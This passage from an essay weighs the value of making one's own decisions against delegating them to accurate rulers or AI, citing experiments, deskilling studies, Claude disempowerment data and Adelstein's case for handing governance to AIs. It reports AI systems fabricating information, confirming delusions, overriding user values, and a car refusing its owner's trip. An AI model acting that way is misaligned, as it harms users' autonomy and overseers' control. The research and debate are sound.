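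In a hypothetical region, 1,000 bakeries each choose their own flour supplier every year. Each baker has a 20% chance of choosing contaminated flour and having to close for a while. If their errors are independent, about 200 bakeries close each year. Each closure costs the region only £1,000, because customers can go to another bakery nearby, so the total loss is about £200,000 a year.

Now suppose a ruler chooses one supplier for all the bakeries and is wrong only 5% of the time. In most years no bakeries close, but about once in twenty years all of them do, which averages 50 closures a year. If nobody can buy bread anywhere, each closure might cost £10,000 instead of £1,000. The average loss is then £500,000 a year, more than twice as much as before, though the ruler makes only a quarter as many errors. Counting only these losses, the ruler would have to be wrong less than 2% of the time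 to do better than the bakers. If closures always cost £1,000, any error rate below 20% would be enough.

A ruler that knew it could be wrong might assign different suppliers to different bakeries, even if it thought one supplier was the best. Contaminated flour would then close only some bakeries, and people could compare the results. But the ruler would still be making one decision about how to spread the risk. If it failed to notice that all the suppliers bought grain from the same mill, one bad harvest could close every bakery in the region. The bakers might not notice this either, and then choosing separately would not protect them.

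## What people do when they can keep or give up a decision

Whether Marta should let a more accurate ruler choose her flour supplier depends partly on how much she values making the choice herself. Economists have tried to measure this value by seeing what people will give up to keep a decision or to be rid of it. Most of the experiments use gambles for small sums, which are very different from choosing a career or a government. But they can separate two motives that are hard to tell apart in ordinary life.

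### Wanting to decide and expecting to decide better

If Marta won't let an expert choose her flour supplier, it may be because she likes running her own business or because she thinks she knows more about flour than the expert does. Only the first motive would give her a reason to keep the decision from a perfect ruler. We can't tell from her refusal which motive she has, and she may not know herself.

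Experimenters have two main ways around this problem. They can find the worst terms on which someone will hand over a decision, then measure how much that person values the same terms when no decision is being handed over. Or they can offer options that the person likes equally, so that neither the person nor a delegate can choose badly.

### A project and a minimum effort

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, used the first method, mostly with students in Zurich. Each "principal" began with the right to run a project and could pass that right to an "agent". Whoever ran the project chose between two versions of it and picked an effort level from 0 to 100, which set the percentage chance of success. Higher effort cost more. The principal named the minimum effort she required from the agent to hand over the project. The agent committed to an effort level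 without knowing this minimum.

In one of the ten games, a principal who kept the project received 220 points if it succeeded and 100 if it failed, minus the cost of her effort. Her most profitable effort level was 60, which cost 36 points and left her with an average of 136. If the agent ran the project in the version he preferred, she received 190 points for success and 100 for failure, with no effort cost. She would then also average 136 points if he chose an effort of 40, so a principal who cared only about her average payoff would delegate if he put in at least that much. If she required an effort of 60 instead, she would delegate only when it earned her an average of at least 154 points, which means she would give up as much as 18 points, or 13% of her payoff, to stay in charge.

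Her attitude to risk or her concern for the agent might also affect the minimum she sets. In the second part of the experiment, Bartling and colleagues therefore turned each principal's choices into pairs of gambles. One gamble had the payoffs she would face if she kept the project, and the other had those she would face if the agent exactly met her minimum. The principals saw the gambles in random order, with no mention of projects or agents, and stated the smallest certain sum they would accept in place of each. Attitudes to risk and fairness should affect these valuations as they affected the original choices, so any difference between a principal's valuations of the two gambles in a pair measures the control premium.

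On average, the 69 principals valued the delegation gambles 16.7% more than the control gambles, so they had turned down terms they would otherwise have preferred. The difference was positive for 83% of them and negative for 16%. It fell to 7.1% when Bartling and colleagues compared the gambles' average payoffs instead of the sums the principals said they would accept for them.

Five of the games had exactly twice the payoffs and costs of the other five, and the premium was about twice as large in them. This is some evidence against the idea that authorship has a fixed value, which large stakes would soon outweigh. But the experiment compared only two levels of stakes, and participants received 75 Swiss francs on average, so the result may not hold for decisions that could ruin someone's life.

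The premium was smallest in the games where the principal's and agent's interests conflicted most. The researchers had expected the opposite. They suggest that people may feel better about a decision that also benefits someone else. Principals were willing to pay for control even in games where both versions of the project were equally good for everyone. Fear of a delegate with different interests therefore can't fully explain the premium, and people might want to make some decisions themselves even under a ruler who wanted only what was good for them.

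### Power, independence or self-reliance

A principal who keeps the project also decides what happens to the agent. She might keep it because she wants power over the agent, because she dislikes being affected by someone else's decision, or because she wants to carry out her own plan. Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, repeated the experiment in France and Japan to find out which of these motives mattered. They analysed the choices of 274 principals, each of whom faced one of three kinds of delegate. The table shows the average control premium in points.

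| Who decides if the principal delegates | France | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 41 | 19 |
| A computer program, on behalf of a person who has no say | 42 | 31 |
| A computer program, with no other person involved | 37 | 41 |

When only a program is involved, the principal has nobody to control and nobody else's decision to avoid. Ferreira and colleagues attribute the premium in that case to self-reliance, which they define as a desire to implement one's own decision. Adding a passive person gives the principal power over someone, and letting that person decide makes the principal depend on that person's choice. Neither change significantly raised the premium in either country. In Japan both seemed to lower it, but the evidence is weak.

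This is a little awkward for republicans, who object to living under another's will. If most people shared that objection, the premium should have been lower with a program, which had no will and picked its effort at random. The results fit better with Lovett and Zuehl's view that citizens would lose something even under an algorithm that coerced nobody. But the experiment barely tests domination, because the principals set the terms of the delegation and could leave after two or three hours.

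Ferreira and colleagues may have overstated self-reliance, because they measured it as the whole premium that remained when no other person was involved. Anything that inflated every premium, such as confusion about the game, would count as self-reliance. They tested several alternative explanations and rejected them, but they also report that Neri and Rommeswinkel, using a different design, found that independence was a motive for keeping control. The only finding the two experiments share is that power over others mattered little.

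### Choosing between equally good options

*Choosing (not) to choose* (Freundt, Herz and Kopp, 2026) reports two online experiments, with 1,422 participants in total, that gave people options they already liked equally. A delegate therefore couldn't choose badly for them, which is as close to a perfect ruler as a laboratory can get.

Participants first made ten choices between two gambles. One always gave a 25% chance of 600 points and a 75% chance of 1,600, for an average of 1,350. The other gave an even chance of 600 points or a larger prize, and a program adjusted that prize after each choice until the participant seemed indifferent between the two gambles. Someone who cared only about the average would be indifferent at a prize of 2,100 points, while a more cautious person would need a larger prize.

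In the second step, participants could choose between the two gambles themselves or let an anonymous stranger choose for them. Delegating was free, while choosing cost up to 600 points in some rounds and earned a bonus in others. The stranger received a fixed payment, so had no stake in the result. Participants liked both gambles equally, so they had no practical reason to pay to choose or to give up a bonus to avoid choosing.

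Most people cared anyway:

- 53.8% would pay to choose for themselves. On average they would give up 14% of the gamble's expected value.
- 19.1% would pay nothing either way.
- 27.1% would pay to have the stranger choose. On average they would give up 9%.

Participants valued choosing at 67 points on average, or 5.0% of expected value. The median was only 12 points, or less than 1%, so a typical participant put very little value on choosing, and some people who valued it a lot raised the average. The sums were also tiny, since 67 points were worth less than seven pence.

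Freundt and colleagues have fairly good evidence that people really were indifferent between the two gambles, which is the main doubt about this method. Among the 743 participants who chose for themselves, 49.3% picked the first gamble and 50.7% the second. Careless answers don't explain the value people put on choosing, because it averaged 5.6% among the half of the sample whose earlier choices were the most consistent. But the researchers had to exclude 370 people whose point of indifference they could not find. A repeat for higher stakes with students in a Swiss laboratory gave a somewhat lower average of 43 points and a median of zero.

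The 5% average is well below the 16.7% premium that Bartling and colleagues found. Freundt and colleagues think this is because their method isolates the wish to choose from other motives, such as dislike of uncertainty about what a delegate will do. Even so, someone who enjoys deciding but finds it tiring may pay nothing, so the 5% figure is closer to the value of authorship minus the effort of deciding than to the value of authorship alone.

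The result also complicates the idea that making a decision oneself is worth a fixed share of what one could lose by deciding wrongly. Neither gamble in this experiment was a wrong choice, so nobody could lose anything by deciding badly, yet most people would pay to choose. In the Zurich experiment, the premium might have doubled because more money was involved or because people had more to lose from a bad decision. Both increased together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

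### A person or a coin

A further experiment with 195 people replaced the stranger with a coin toss. The average value of choosing fell from 67 points to 33. Of the participants, 46.7% would pay to choose and 31.3% would pay to leave the decision to the coin. Among those who had made the most consistent choices, the average was 15 points, which was not significantly different from zero.

This suggests that people pay in good part to avoid having another person decide for them, which is roughly the effect Ferreira and colleagues failed to find. The two results may not conflict, because Ferreira's principals had already chosen a project and effort level, which delegating to anything would have cancelled, while Freundt's participants had no preferred option to lose. It is also unclear whether tossing a coin gives up a choice at all, since someone who deliberately leaves a matter to chance has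 arguably decided how to settle it. People may resist letting an AI decide more if they see it as another person than if they see it as a kind of coin, but neither experiment shows which way they would see it.

Some people may simply like or dislike randomness. Freundt and colleagues say they can't rule out that their participants treated the stranger as a randomising device. They cite an earlier study by Agranov and Ortoleva in which 29% of people paid to have a choice between gambles made at random, which is close to the share who paid to delegate in their own study.

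### How common the wish to choose is

Other studies confirm that many people value choosing, but they disagree on whether the average person does. In *A Cross-Country Study of Preferences for Choice Autonomy*, Freundt and Herz tested samples of the general population in nine countries. They found that a preference for choosing was widespread but much stronger in some countries than in others, and stronger among people who valued self-reliance and personal identity. The differences between countries were not related to individualism, but they may be related to how readily people accept hierarchy.

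*The Value of Choice*, by Grüner and Rohde, found the opposite on average in a large German sample. Participants could take a gamble that had already been selected for them, or reject it and choose between two others. They tended to favour the preselected gamble, and Grüner and Rohde estimate that the average person would pay to avoid the additional choice. Participants could see the preselected gamble and turn it down, so they didn't have to submit to a stranger's judgment. People may therefore be happy to accept a recommendation even if they would resist an order. If so, the result supports having a perfect adviser more than it supports having a perfect ruler.

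People may also think choice is valuable for others. *Freedom counts* (Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 4,902 people in ten countries, who compared sets of options as spectators in a context relevant to policy. An overwhelming majority gave weight to freedom for its own sake, and most measured freedom by the number of options. By that measure, a ruler that removed only the bad options would still make people less free. But spectators give up nothing by saying that others should have more choice, so their answers are less informative than how much people will give up to keep a decision of their own.

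### Handing decisions to machines

Recent experiments suggest that people are often reluctant to hand over decisions at all, whether to a person or a machine. Many researchers have argued instead that people have "algorithm aversion", a reluctance to rely on a machine's judgment even when it is better than a person's. If they are right, people would more readily accept a human philosopher-king than an equally wise machine.

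*Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2025) reports two laboratory experiments, one on hiring and one on forecasting, in which participants earned money according to the results. Each participant could delegate to an AI and, separately, to a person. Participants delegated to both less than they should have, even after learning that both performed better than they did, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI than to the person. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf conclude that apparent distrust of AI may largely be a wish to keep control.

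That is plausible, but the evidence for it is less clear than in the experiments with gambles. Participants who learn that a delegate does better on average may still believe that they are exceptions, or that they can spot the cases it gets wrong. They may then keep the decision because they expect to decide better, and might gladly delegate if convinced otherwise.

People's willingness to delegate also depends on how a machine makes its decisions. *Trust in Interactions with AI Systems*, by Suraci, Cubitt and Starmer, reports experiments in which most people were happy from the start to let an algorithm pick gambles for them if it maximised the average payoff. Noticeably fewer would delegate to an algorithm that tried to work out from their earlier choices what they would pick themselves. Dissatisfaction with its choices was not the main reason. People may find a simple rule easier to trust,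 or they may dislike having a machine infer what they want. A perfect ruler that chose people's careers would have to infer what everyone wants.

In *Beyond algorithm aversion*, Schaap and Bosse (2025) studied how people weigh control against better results. Participants compared a human expert with an algorithm and rated which they would prefer. Each either left the participant the final say or acted automatically, and each offered either good or poorer results. The expected return was 21% or 3% in the investment experiments, and the accuracy of the match was 95% or 75% in the dating experiment. The table shows roughly how much of the variation in people's preferences each factor explained, with the effects for the human and the algorithm added together.

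| Experiment | Participants | Better results | Keeping the final say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaginary investment | 211 | 46% | 3% |
| Investment of £1 in real money | 210 | 46% | less than 1% |
| Imaginary dating service | 210 | 18% | 28% |

With real money, having the final say made no significant difference. In dating, it mattered more than accuracy. Most people preferred the algorithm when only it left them the final say, and the human expert when only the expert did. People slightly favoured the human in dating overall, but Schaap and Bosse found no such preference in investment.

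The contrast supports the idea that authorship matters most in decisions that express what a person cares about, since few people see investing a pound for one minute as an expression of character. But the percentages depend on what the experimenters offered. Control might have mattered more in investment if the returns had been 10% and 11% instead of 3% and 21%. The dating experiment was also hypothetical, and people may overstate how much they would insist on control when a choice isn't real. Control had a small effect in the imaginary investment and no detectable effect in the real one.

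In two experiments with 5,639 participants, *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) found more demand for delegating a moral decision to an AI than to a human. Earlier research had found scepticism about AI in moral matters.

People may want to delegate a moral decision even if they don't trust the delegate's moral judgment. Bartling and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which some people handed over a choice between a fair and an unfair division of money, though the delegate had the same financial interest as they did and nobody could punish them for being unfair. They seem to have wanted someone else to make the uncomfortable choice. A ruler that took over every hard moral decision might be popular for the same reason, though Mill would have considered this one of the worst things about it.

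### Polls on replacing politicians

In polls about government itself, the answers depend heavily on the question. In 2019, researchers at IE University in Spain asked Europeans about letting an AI make important decisions about running their country, and about 25% were in favour. In 2021, they asked people in eleven countries about replacing some members of their national parliament with an AI with access to citizens' data, and 51% of Europeans were in favour. Support was 66% in Spain and 75% in China, while 69% of people in Britain and 60% in the United States were against.

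The two polls asked different questions, so they don't show that support for rule by AI doubled in two years. The 2021 question combined two proposals, and someone fed up with politicians might have said yes mainly to having fewer of them. An AI with some of the seats in a parliament would share power with human members, who could outvote it. Neither question specified how good the AI's decisions would be, so supporters may have imagined an honest expert while opponents imagined a faulty program. Both polls were taken before most people had used a chatbot that could discuss a budget.

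A poll about a perfect AI ruler would have to ask people to assume that the AI was always right, with separate questions about an AI that voters could dismiss and one they could not. Even then, many people would probably reject the assumption and answer about real AI systems instead.

### From small gambles to a constitution

The experiment behind the 5% figure measured the value of one more choice to people who already had plenty. Freundt and colleagues suggest that autonomy may be like other goods, which are worth less to a person the more of them they have. Someone with a working tap won't pay much for a glass of water, but would pay a lot to avoid losing all water for good. A ruler that made every decision would take away the most valuable choices along with the trivial ones. This is one reason the figure doesn't show that people should accept any ruler that improves their lives by more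 than 5%.

We can also learn very little about voting from the experiments, because a participant who paid to choose made the whole decision, while a resident has one vote in 10,000. None of them measured what people would pay to keep such a vote. People might pay less for it than for full control because one vote changes so little, or more because they value governing the town together.

A preference also doesn't prove that something is valuable. Choosing may be good even for people who pay to avoid it, just as exercise is good for people who dislike it. People who have never had much say may have learned not to want any. People who pay to choose could also be mistaken, if they are paying for a feeling of control that doesn't improve their lives. A right to decide, such as a patient's right to refuse an operation, doesn't depend on wanting to use it.

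An instrumentalist can accept all these findings and treat the wish to choose as one more taste that a good government should satisfy. A perfect ruler would know how much each resident enjoyed choosing, and would leave decisions to those who enjoyed it enough to make up for their mistakes. Marta might choose her own flour while the ruler chose for the baker in the next street. Both would have what they wanted, but only as long as the ruler thought it best.

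People's preferences may also depend on whether they had the choice to begin with. Participants in these experiments started with a choice and could give it away. Freundt and colleagues acknowledge that some of them might have been happier if they had never had the option and someone had picked a gamble for them. Residents born sixty years after the town installed a permanent ruler would never have had the vote. They might not miss it, but that wouldn't tell us whether their grandparents were right to give it up.

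People differ in how much they want to decide for themselves, and those differences may matter more than the average. In private life they are a reason to let each person choose how much to delegate, since Marta can keep a decision that her neighbour gladly gives away. But residents can't each choose who controls the town's budget. Those who dislike choosing can skip the vote if the town governs itself, though they will still suffer from their neighbours' mistakes, while those who want a say can't keep one if the town hands the budget to a ruler.

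## AI that decides better than people in personal life

Most objections to a perfect ruler's power don't apply to an AI adviser that people are free to ignore, even if it is right far more often than they are. A baker who lets an AI system order her flour can take the job back next week, and other bakers can go on choosing their own. But even when nobody commands them, people can give up decisions by habit, because following good advice is easier than thinking decisions through.

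### From advice to deference

At first, Marta asks the system which flour to buy, reads its reasons and compares them with her own view. After fifty good recommendations, she accepts whatever it suggests unless something looks wrong. Later she lets it place the orders, and soon she stops opening the summaries it sends. She could have refused at any stage, but she never decided to stop choosing her flour.

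Dating apps may be heading the same way. Krook (2025) reports in *When Autonomy Breaks* that users have become frustrated with swiping through profiles. Tinder was testing a system that picks matches for them, and the head of Bumble was exploring chatbots that would "date each other" to see whether their owners were compatible.

It is hard to say exactly when Marta stops being the author of her purchases. On Lovett and Zuehl's account, a person is the author of a result only if her own choices help to cause it. Marta's choices help to cause her purchases while she reads the system's reasons and might refuse. Once orders go through unread, her choices explain why she uses this system, but not why she buys this flour. She may keep some authorship if she has told the system what she cares about, such as buying from local mills, and would notice if it stopped doing that. If she no longer knows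 enough about flour to notice, she is like the residents who still have their December vote but can't tell when to use it.

### What people already hand over

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude from one week of December 2025. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They call people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. They could rarely tell from a conversation what someone valued, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, using AI models to rate each conversation on a four-level scale from none to severe.

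Severe ratings were rare. The most common kind, in which the AI confirmed a delusion or made up information, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, and users handed over their moral judgments or most of their personal decisions even less often. People clearly don't delegate only dull choices. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those about health, but in less than 1% of those about software. Part of this gap follows from the definition, because people who ask an AI to write a program usually aren't handing over a question of values.

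Some users asked AI what to say throughout a romance and received complete messages, with instructions on when to send them. Others asked for guidance on almost everything they did, including whether to shower or eat first. A few regretted sending messages the AI had written, and said things like "it wasn't me". Signs that users had acted against their own values appeared in only 0.018% of conversations, but this is probably an underestimate, since someone who regrets a message has little reason to tell the AI.

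Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, but approval was well below average in the conversations that showed signs of regret. People's satisfaction with advice when they receive it is therefore a poor guide to whether they will later be glad they followed it. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the high ratings may reflect a robust desire to defer, which would fit the laboratory finding that some people pay to have someone else choose.

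These figures are rough. They cover one company's assistant, and the researchers could not follow a user from one conversation to the next. The AI's ratings were within one level of a human's in over 95% of test cases, but on a four-level scale that allows a lot of error.

The definition also misses part of what authorship involves. If an AI wrote exactly the apology Marta would have wanted to write, her action would fit her values, so she would not count as disempowered. But her friend might reasonably feel Marta had not written to her.

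### What happens to people's skills

People who defer by habit can find it hard to stop if they have lost the ability to decide without help. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on this, which studied nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. It involved about fifty classrooms and four ninety-minute maths sessions in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. The researchers randomly divided the students into three groups, which practised with an ordinary chat assistant based on GPT-4, a tutoring version of it, or only textbooks and notes. Knowledge at Wharton explains that the tutoring version drew on input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers.

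Both assistants helped during practice. When the students later worked without AI, those who had used the ordinary assistant scored 17% lower than those who had never had an assistant. The tutoring version largely avoided this harm.

Even a few minutes of help from an AI can affect how people perform without it. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave some participants an assistant that already had the solutions to a series of fraction problems, then removed it without warning and set three more problems. In their first experiment, participants who had used the AI solved 57% of the final problems and skipped 20%, while those who had worked alone solved 74% and skipped 11%. But the researchers had excluded people who solved too few of the earlier problems, and weak students were less likely to be excluded if they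 had the AI.

A second experiment, with 585 people in the final sample, fixed this by testing everyone beforehand. The gap shrank, with AI users solving 71% of the final problems and people without AI solving 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant. The 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. The groups had similar scores at the start, but they chose how to use the AI, so the most determined people may have asked for hints. Participants also earned the same however well they did, which gave them little reason to persist after losing the assistant.

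In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from a research programme at Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested 52 programmers who had to learn an unfamiliar library, a collection of ready-made code. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. On a quiz taken afterwards without AI, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to eleven minutes writing questions to the assistant. The results depended on how people used the assistant.

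| How programmers used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Kept asking it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
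| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

These groups are tiny, and again people sorted themselves into them. Apart from two people who scored 86%, even the better groups only matched the programmers who had no AI. It is reasonable to believe that asking for explanations harms learning less than copying answers does, but the table is weak evidence that it teaches people more than working alone.

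The gap between the AI users and the others was widest on questions about finding errors in code. People need that skill to catch an assistant's mistakes, so the gap would matter much less if the assistant were perfect.

People may also fail to notice that they have lost skill. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026), people solved logic puzzles before, during and after a period when they could ask an AI for help. Those who had asked for help did worse once it was gone, and their results with the AI made their later unaided performance look better than it was. Someone who judges her ability by her assisted work will therefore underestimate how often she errs when deciding alone.

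### Doctors with and without AI

Evidence from hospitals is more mixed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres who perform colonoscopies to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before their centres introduced an AI system that highlights possible growths, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without the AI in the three months after (a fall of 6 percentage points, 95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

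This result is worrying because missed adenomas can kill people. But the doctors were not randomly assigned to use AI, and patients may have differed between the two periods. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, urging caution about blaming AI alone.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such decline in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of examinations before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. For inexperienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards. The difference between before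 and after almost disappeared when the researchers adjusted for differences between individual doctors, some of whom did only a few examinations in the last phase.

The Norwegian estimates are precise enough to make a fall as large as the Polish one unlikely there, but they do not rule out a smaller one. The results may also differ because the Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while their centres still used it routinely, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. People may pay less attention when they are used to having help nearby, and become attentive again once they know it has gone.

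Training with AI can make people better at working without it. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared three doctors who had trained with AI and three who had not. In their first 1,000 unaided examinations each, those who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients and the others in 30.3%. The researchers think the AI's frequent alerts taught trainees to look more carefully. That is plausible, but with three doctors in each group, the difference might reflect individual ability instead of training.

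*ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports similar evidence from mathematics. In its experiment with 274 people, those who practised with help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, while those without help improved by about 2%. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), which reviews several of these experiments, also cites one by Karny and colleagues in which AI helped people at the time but left no detectable gain or loss afterwards.

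The harm is clearest when people are still learning a skill and the AI does the part they need to practise. Most of the experiments lasted minutes or weeks, so we can't infer from them what happens to someone who consults an AI about everything for thirty years.

### Krook's conservatorship

Krook thinks such a life would be a disaster even if the AI were perfectly benevolent and always gave good advice. His argument rests on four assumptions:

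1. People have autonomy, and nothing can adequately compensate them for losing it.
2. AI will become better than people at a wide range of tasks.
3. People will hand over more and more decisions, until it seems illogical to make their own and get worse results.
4. Institutions will come to prefer the AI's decisions and resist human ones.

He compares the outcome to a conservatorship, in which a court gives a guardian control over the life of someone it considers incapable of managing alone. His example is the singer Britney Spears, whose father had such control from 2008 to 2021, while she continued to perform. An AI that decided everything would put all of humanity under a guardian, and people would lose the skills they needed to end the guardianship.

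The first and third assumptions seem to conflict. If nothing can make up for the loss of autonomy, it can't be illogical to keep making one's own decisions. Krook could answer that each decision is worth handing over when considered alone. Suppose Marta has 200 decisions, and handing over any one of them would save her £5 and take away only a little of her authorship. She might accept every time and end up £1,000 richer with no decisions left, though she would never have agreed to give up all 200 at once for £1,000. This explains well how sensible people could drift into a life they would reject.

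It doesn't follow that they will. Marta can notice what is happening and take some decisions back, which someone under a conservatorship can't do without a court, so the comparison depends mostly on the fourth assumption. If insurers charged bakers more for choosing their own suppliers, or banks lent only to people who followed the AI's financial plan, she could refuse in theory but might not be able to afford to. Krook imagines a self-driving car that won't take its owner to a best friend's birthday party because the roads are too wet. That car no longer just advises its owner but takes away the choice, even if staying at home is safer.

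Krook is less convincing when he argues that people who have lost their freedom cannot be truly happy. He relies on the history of American slavery, whose defenders claimed that enslaved people were content. That claim was false and self-serving, but we can learn little from it about someone who willingly lets a helpful machine plan her week. His case would be stronger if he granted that she might be happy and argued that her life still lacked something.

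### Dull choices and choices that matter

The counterargument is that handing over some decisions gives people more control of their lives. Krook himself reports insurance data showing 92% fewer bodily injury claims for Waymo's self-driving cars than for human drivers. Few people express their deepest values through routine driving. If the AI also took over Marta's tax forms and flour orders, she might gain ten hours a week for her recipes or her friends.

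Losing a skill in this way doesn't necessarily make people less free. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who have satellite navigation and can no longer navigate by the stars. They lose something only if the skill was part of seeing the world accurately, knowing what they value or acting on it.

Every part of private life contains both of the kinds of case distinguished earlier, goods that people must choose for themselves and decisions in which only the result matters.

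| Area | Mostly a matter of results | Depends on the person's own choice |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Spotting a growth during an examination | Whether to risk the use of a hand for a longer life |
| Money | Finding the account with the lowest fees | How much to lend a brother who may not repay it |
| Work | Remembering the commands in a code library | Whether to be a nurse or a baker |
| Relationships | Finding an evening when everyone is free | Whether to forgive a friend, and what to say |

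People seem to make a similar distinction. Krook cites a survey in which people were willing to use AI for advice about tax, tenancy and traffic law, but not about divorce. In the conversations Sharma and colleagues studied, however, many others asked AI for advice about personal matters.

A single task can also combine a dull decision with a personal one. Suppose the AI finds that Marta could save £300 a year by changing supplier, but her present supplier is an old friend who gave her credit in her first winter. If the AI switched without asking, it would be treating a question about loyalty as a question about price, with a correct answer. A perfect assistant would recognise this and ask her. With a fallible one, she has to check now and then whether the decisions she leaves to it are still dull.

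People may also not use the time they save for what they care about. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, point out that social media feeds already lead people to scroll for longer than they meant to. If Marta spends her ten hours scrolling, having fewer decisions to make won't have given her more control over her life.

### Designs that keep people deciding

An assistant can hold back its answer, as the tutoring version did in Turkey. It could ask Marta what she thinks before answering, since people tend to learn more from an explanation after they have tried a problem. If she were choosing a career, it could describe what nursing and baking are like, explain what she would have to give up for each, and give its own opinion only if she asked. A developer could also make help slightly less convenient, since people in Wu and colleagues' experiment asked for help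 more often when it cost less.

*Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* describes an AI mentoring scheme for disadvantaged students that banned the AI from giving answers and had it focus on strategy and reflection. The researchers conclude that AI with such limits can help students manage their own learning. This is encouraging for schools, but adults who want a task done, such as filling in a tax form, may switch to an assistant that does it for them.

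Sturgeon and colleagues tested whether ordinary assistants support human agency, which they define as people's capacity to shape their future by what they do. They ran 3,000 simulated requests on 25 models, and another AI model scored the replies. The requests tested six kinds of behaviour:

- asking questions when a request leaves out something important
- respecting the user's values, however unusual
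- correcting false information
- leaving important life decisions to the user
- helping people to learn
- declining to act as a partner or close friend

In one test of learning, a student asks for help understanding a statistical result but doesn't want to be told the explanation. The assistant starts with ten points and loses seven if it gives the answer and four if it asks no guiding questions. In the tests of values, users care more about something odd, such as palindromes, than about money, and an assistant scores poorly if it steers them towards the money.

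Support for agency was low to moderate overall, and more capable models did not consistently do better. Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on respecting unusual values. This matters for Marta because an AI that thinks nursing suits her better might treat her love of the bakery as a mistake to correct.

The benchmark measures how assistants behave in a single reply, not what happens to the people who use them. Some of its standards are also debatable. An assistant loses points for making a major decision at the user's request, even if the user says that deciding is too stressful. This protects people who would regret delegating. But someone who has thought carefully and wants to leave the choice to a trusted adviser is also exercising autonomy, and could find the refusal patronising.

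A more ambitious approach is to train assistants to increase what users are able to do. Sturgeon and colleagues mention a measure of "empowerment" from research on reinforcement learning, in which AI systems learn from rewards. Empowerment is how much an agent's actions affect what happens to it later. An assistant rewarded for increasing Marta's empowerment would try to give her more influence over her future, instead of steering her towards the future it rated best. But the measure doesn't account for which options she wants, so the assistant might keep five careers open for her rather than help her settle happily into one.

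Ordinary training doesn't seem to solve the problem. Developers often train assistants with a preference model, which predicts which replies people will like. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts that invited an assistant to take over, generated 32 replies to each, and used a preference model to pick the best. The chosen replies were about as likely to be disempowering as replies picked at random, even though less disempowering ones were often available. The model had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, but apparently this was not enough to make it favour replies that leave people in charge.

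### Rules for assistants

Developers also publish rules for how their models should behave. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) checked 16 models, most from 2024 and 2025, against rules from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. When each company's own models judged the replies, Anthropic's models followed their company's rules in about 82% of cases, OpenAI's in 76% and Google's in 64%. A developer's promise that its model will respect users' choices is therefore not enough to show that it will.

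One of OpenAI's rules at the time shows how hard it is to write such a promise. It required the assistant to try to prevent imminent harm without being "judgemental about the situation or prescriptive about the solution", to admit its lack of training, and to offer only general advice. So the AI judges marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR, the emergency treatment for someone whose heart has stopped.

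A bystander in that situation has already decided to save a life and needs to know how, so precise instructions don't take the decision away from her. The same rule would work much better if Marta asked whether to give up the bakery, because an assistant that gave her instructions would be telling her what to want.

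## AI that governs

Marta can ignore an assistant that tells her to give up the bakery, but she couldn't ignore an AI that set her taxes. The philosophy blogger Matthew Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog (2026), argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that humanity should one day give AIs that kind of power. In the hand-off he proposes, AIs would make most of the high-stakes decisions that humans now make.

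### Adelstein's case for hand-off

Adelstein expects AIs to have three advantages over human rulers:

- **Virtue.** Evolution had no interest in making people good, but developers can aim directly at honesty and compassion, so he sees little limit to how virtuous an AI could become. He says he would generally prefer Claude's decisions to those of most presidents, if Claude were coherent enough for the job.
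- **Competence.** Future rulers will face very hard problems, such as how to share out the resources of space without wasting them in a race to grab them.
- **Speed.** Technology may advance so quickly that some threats require a response faster than any human could give.

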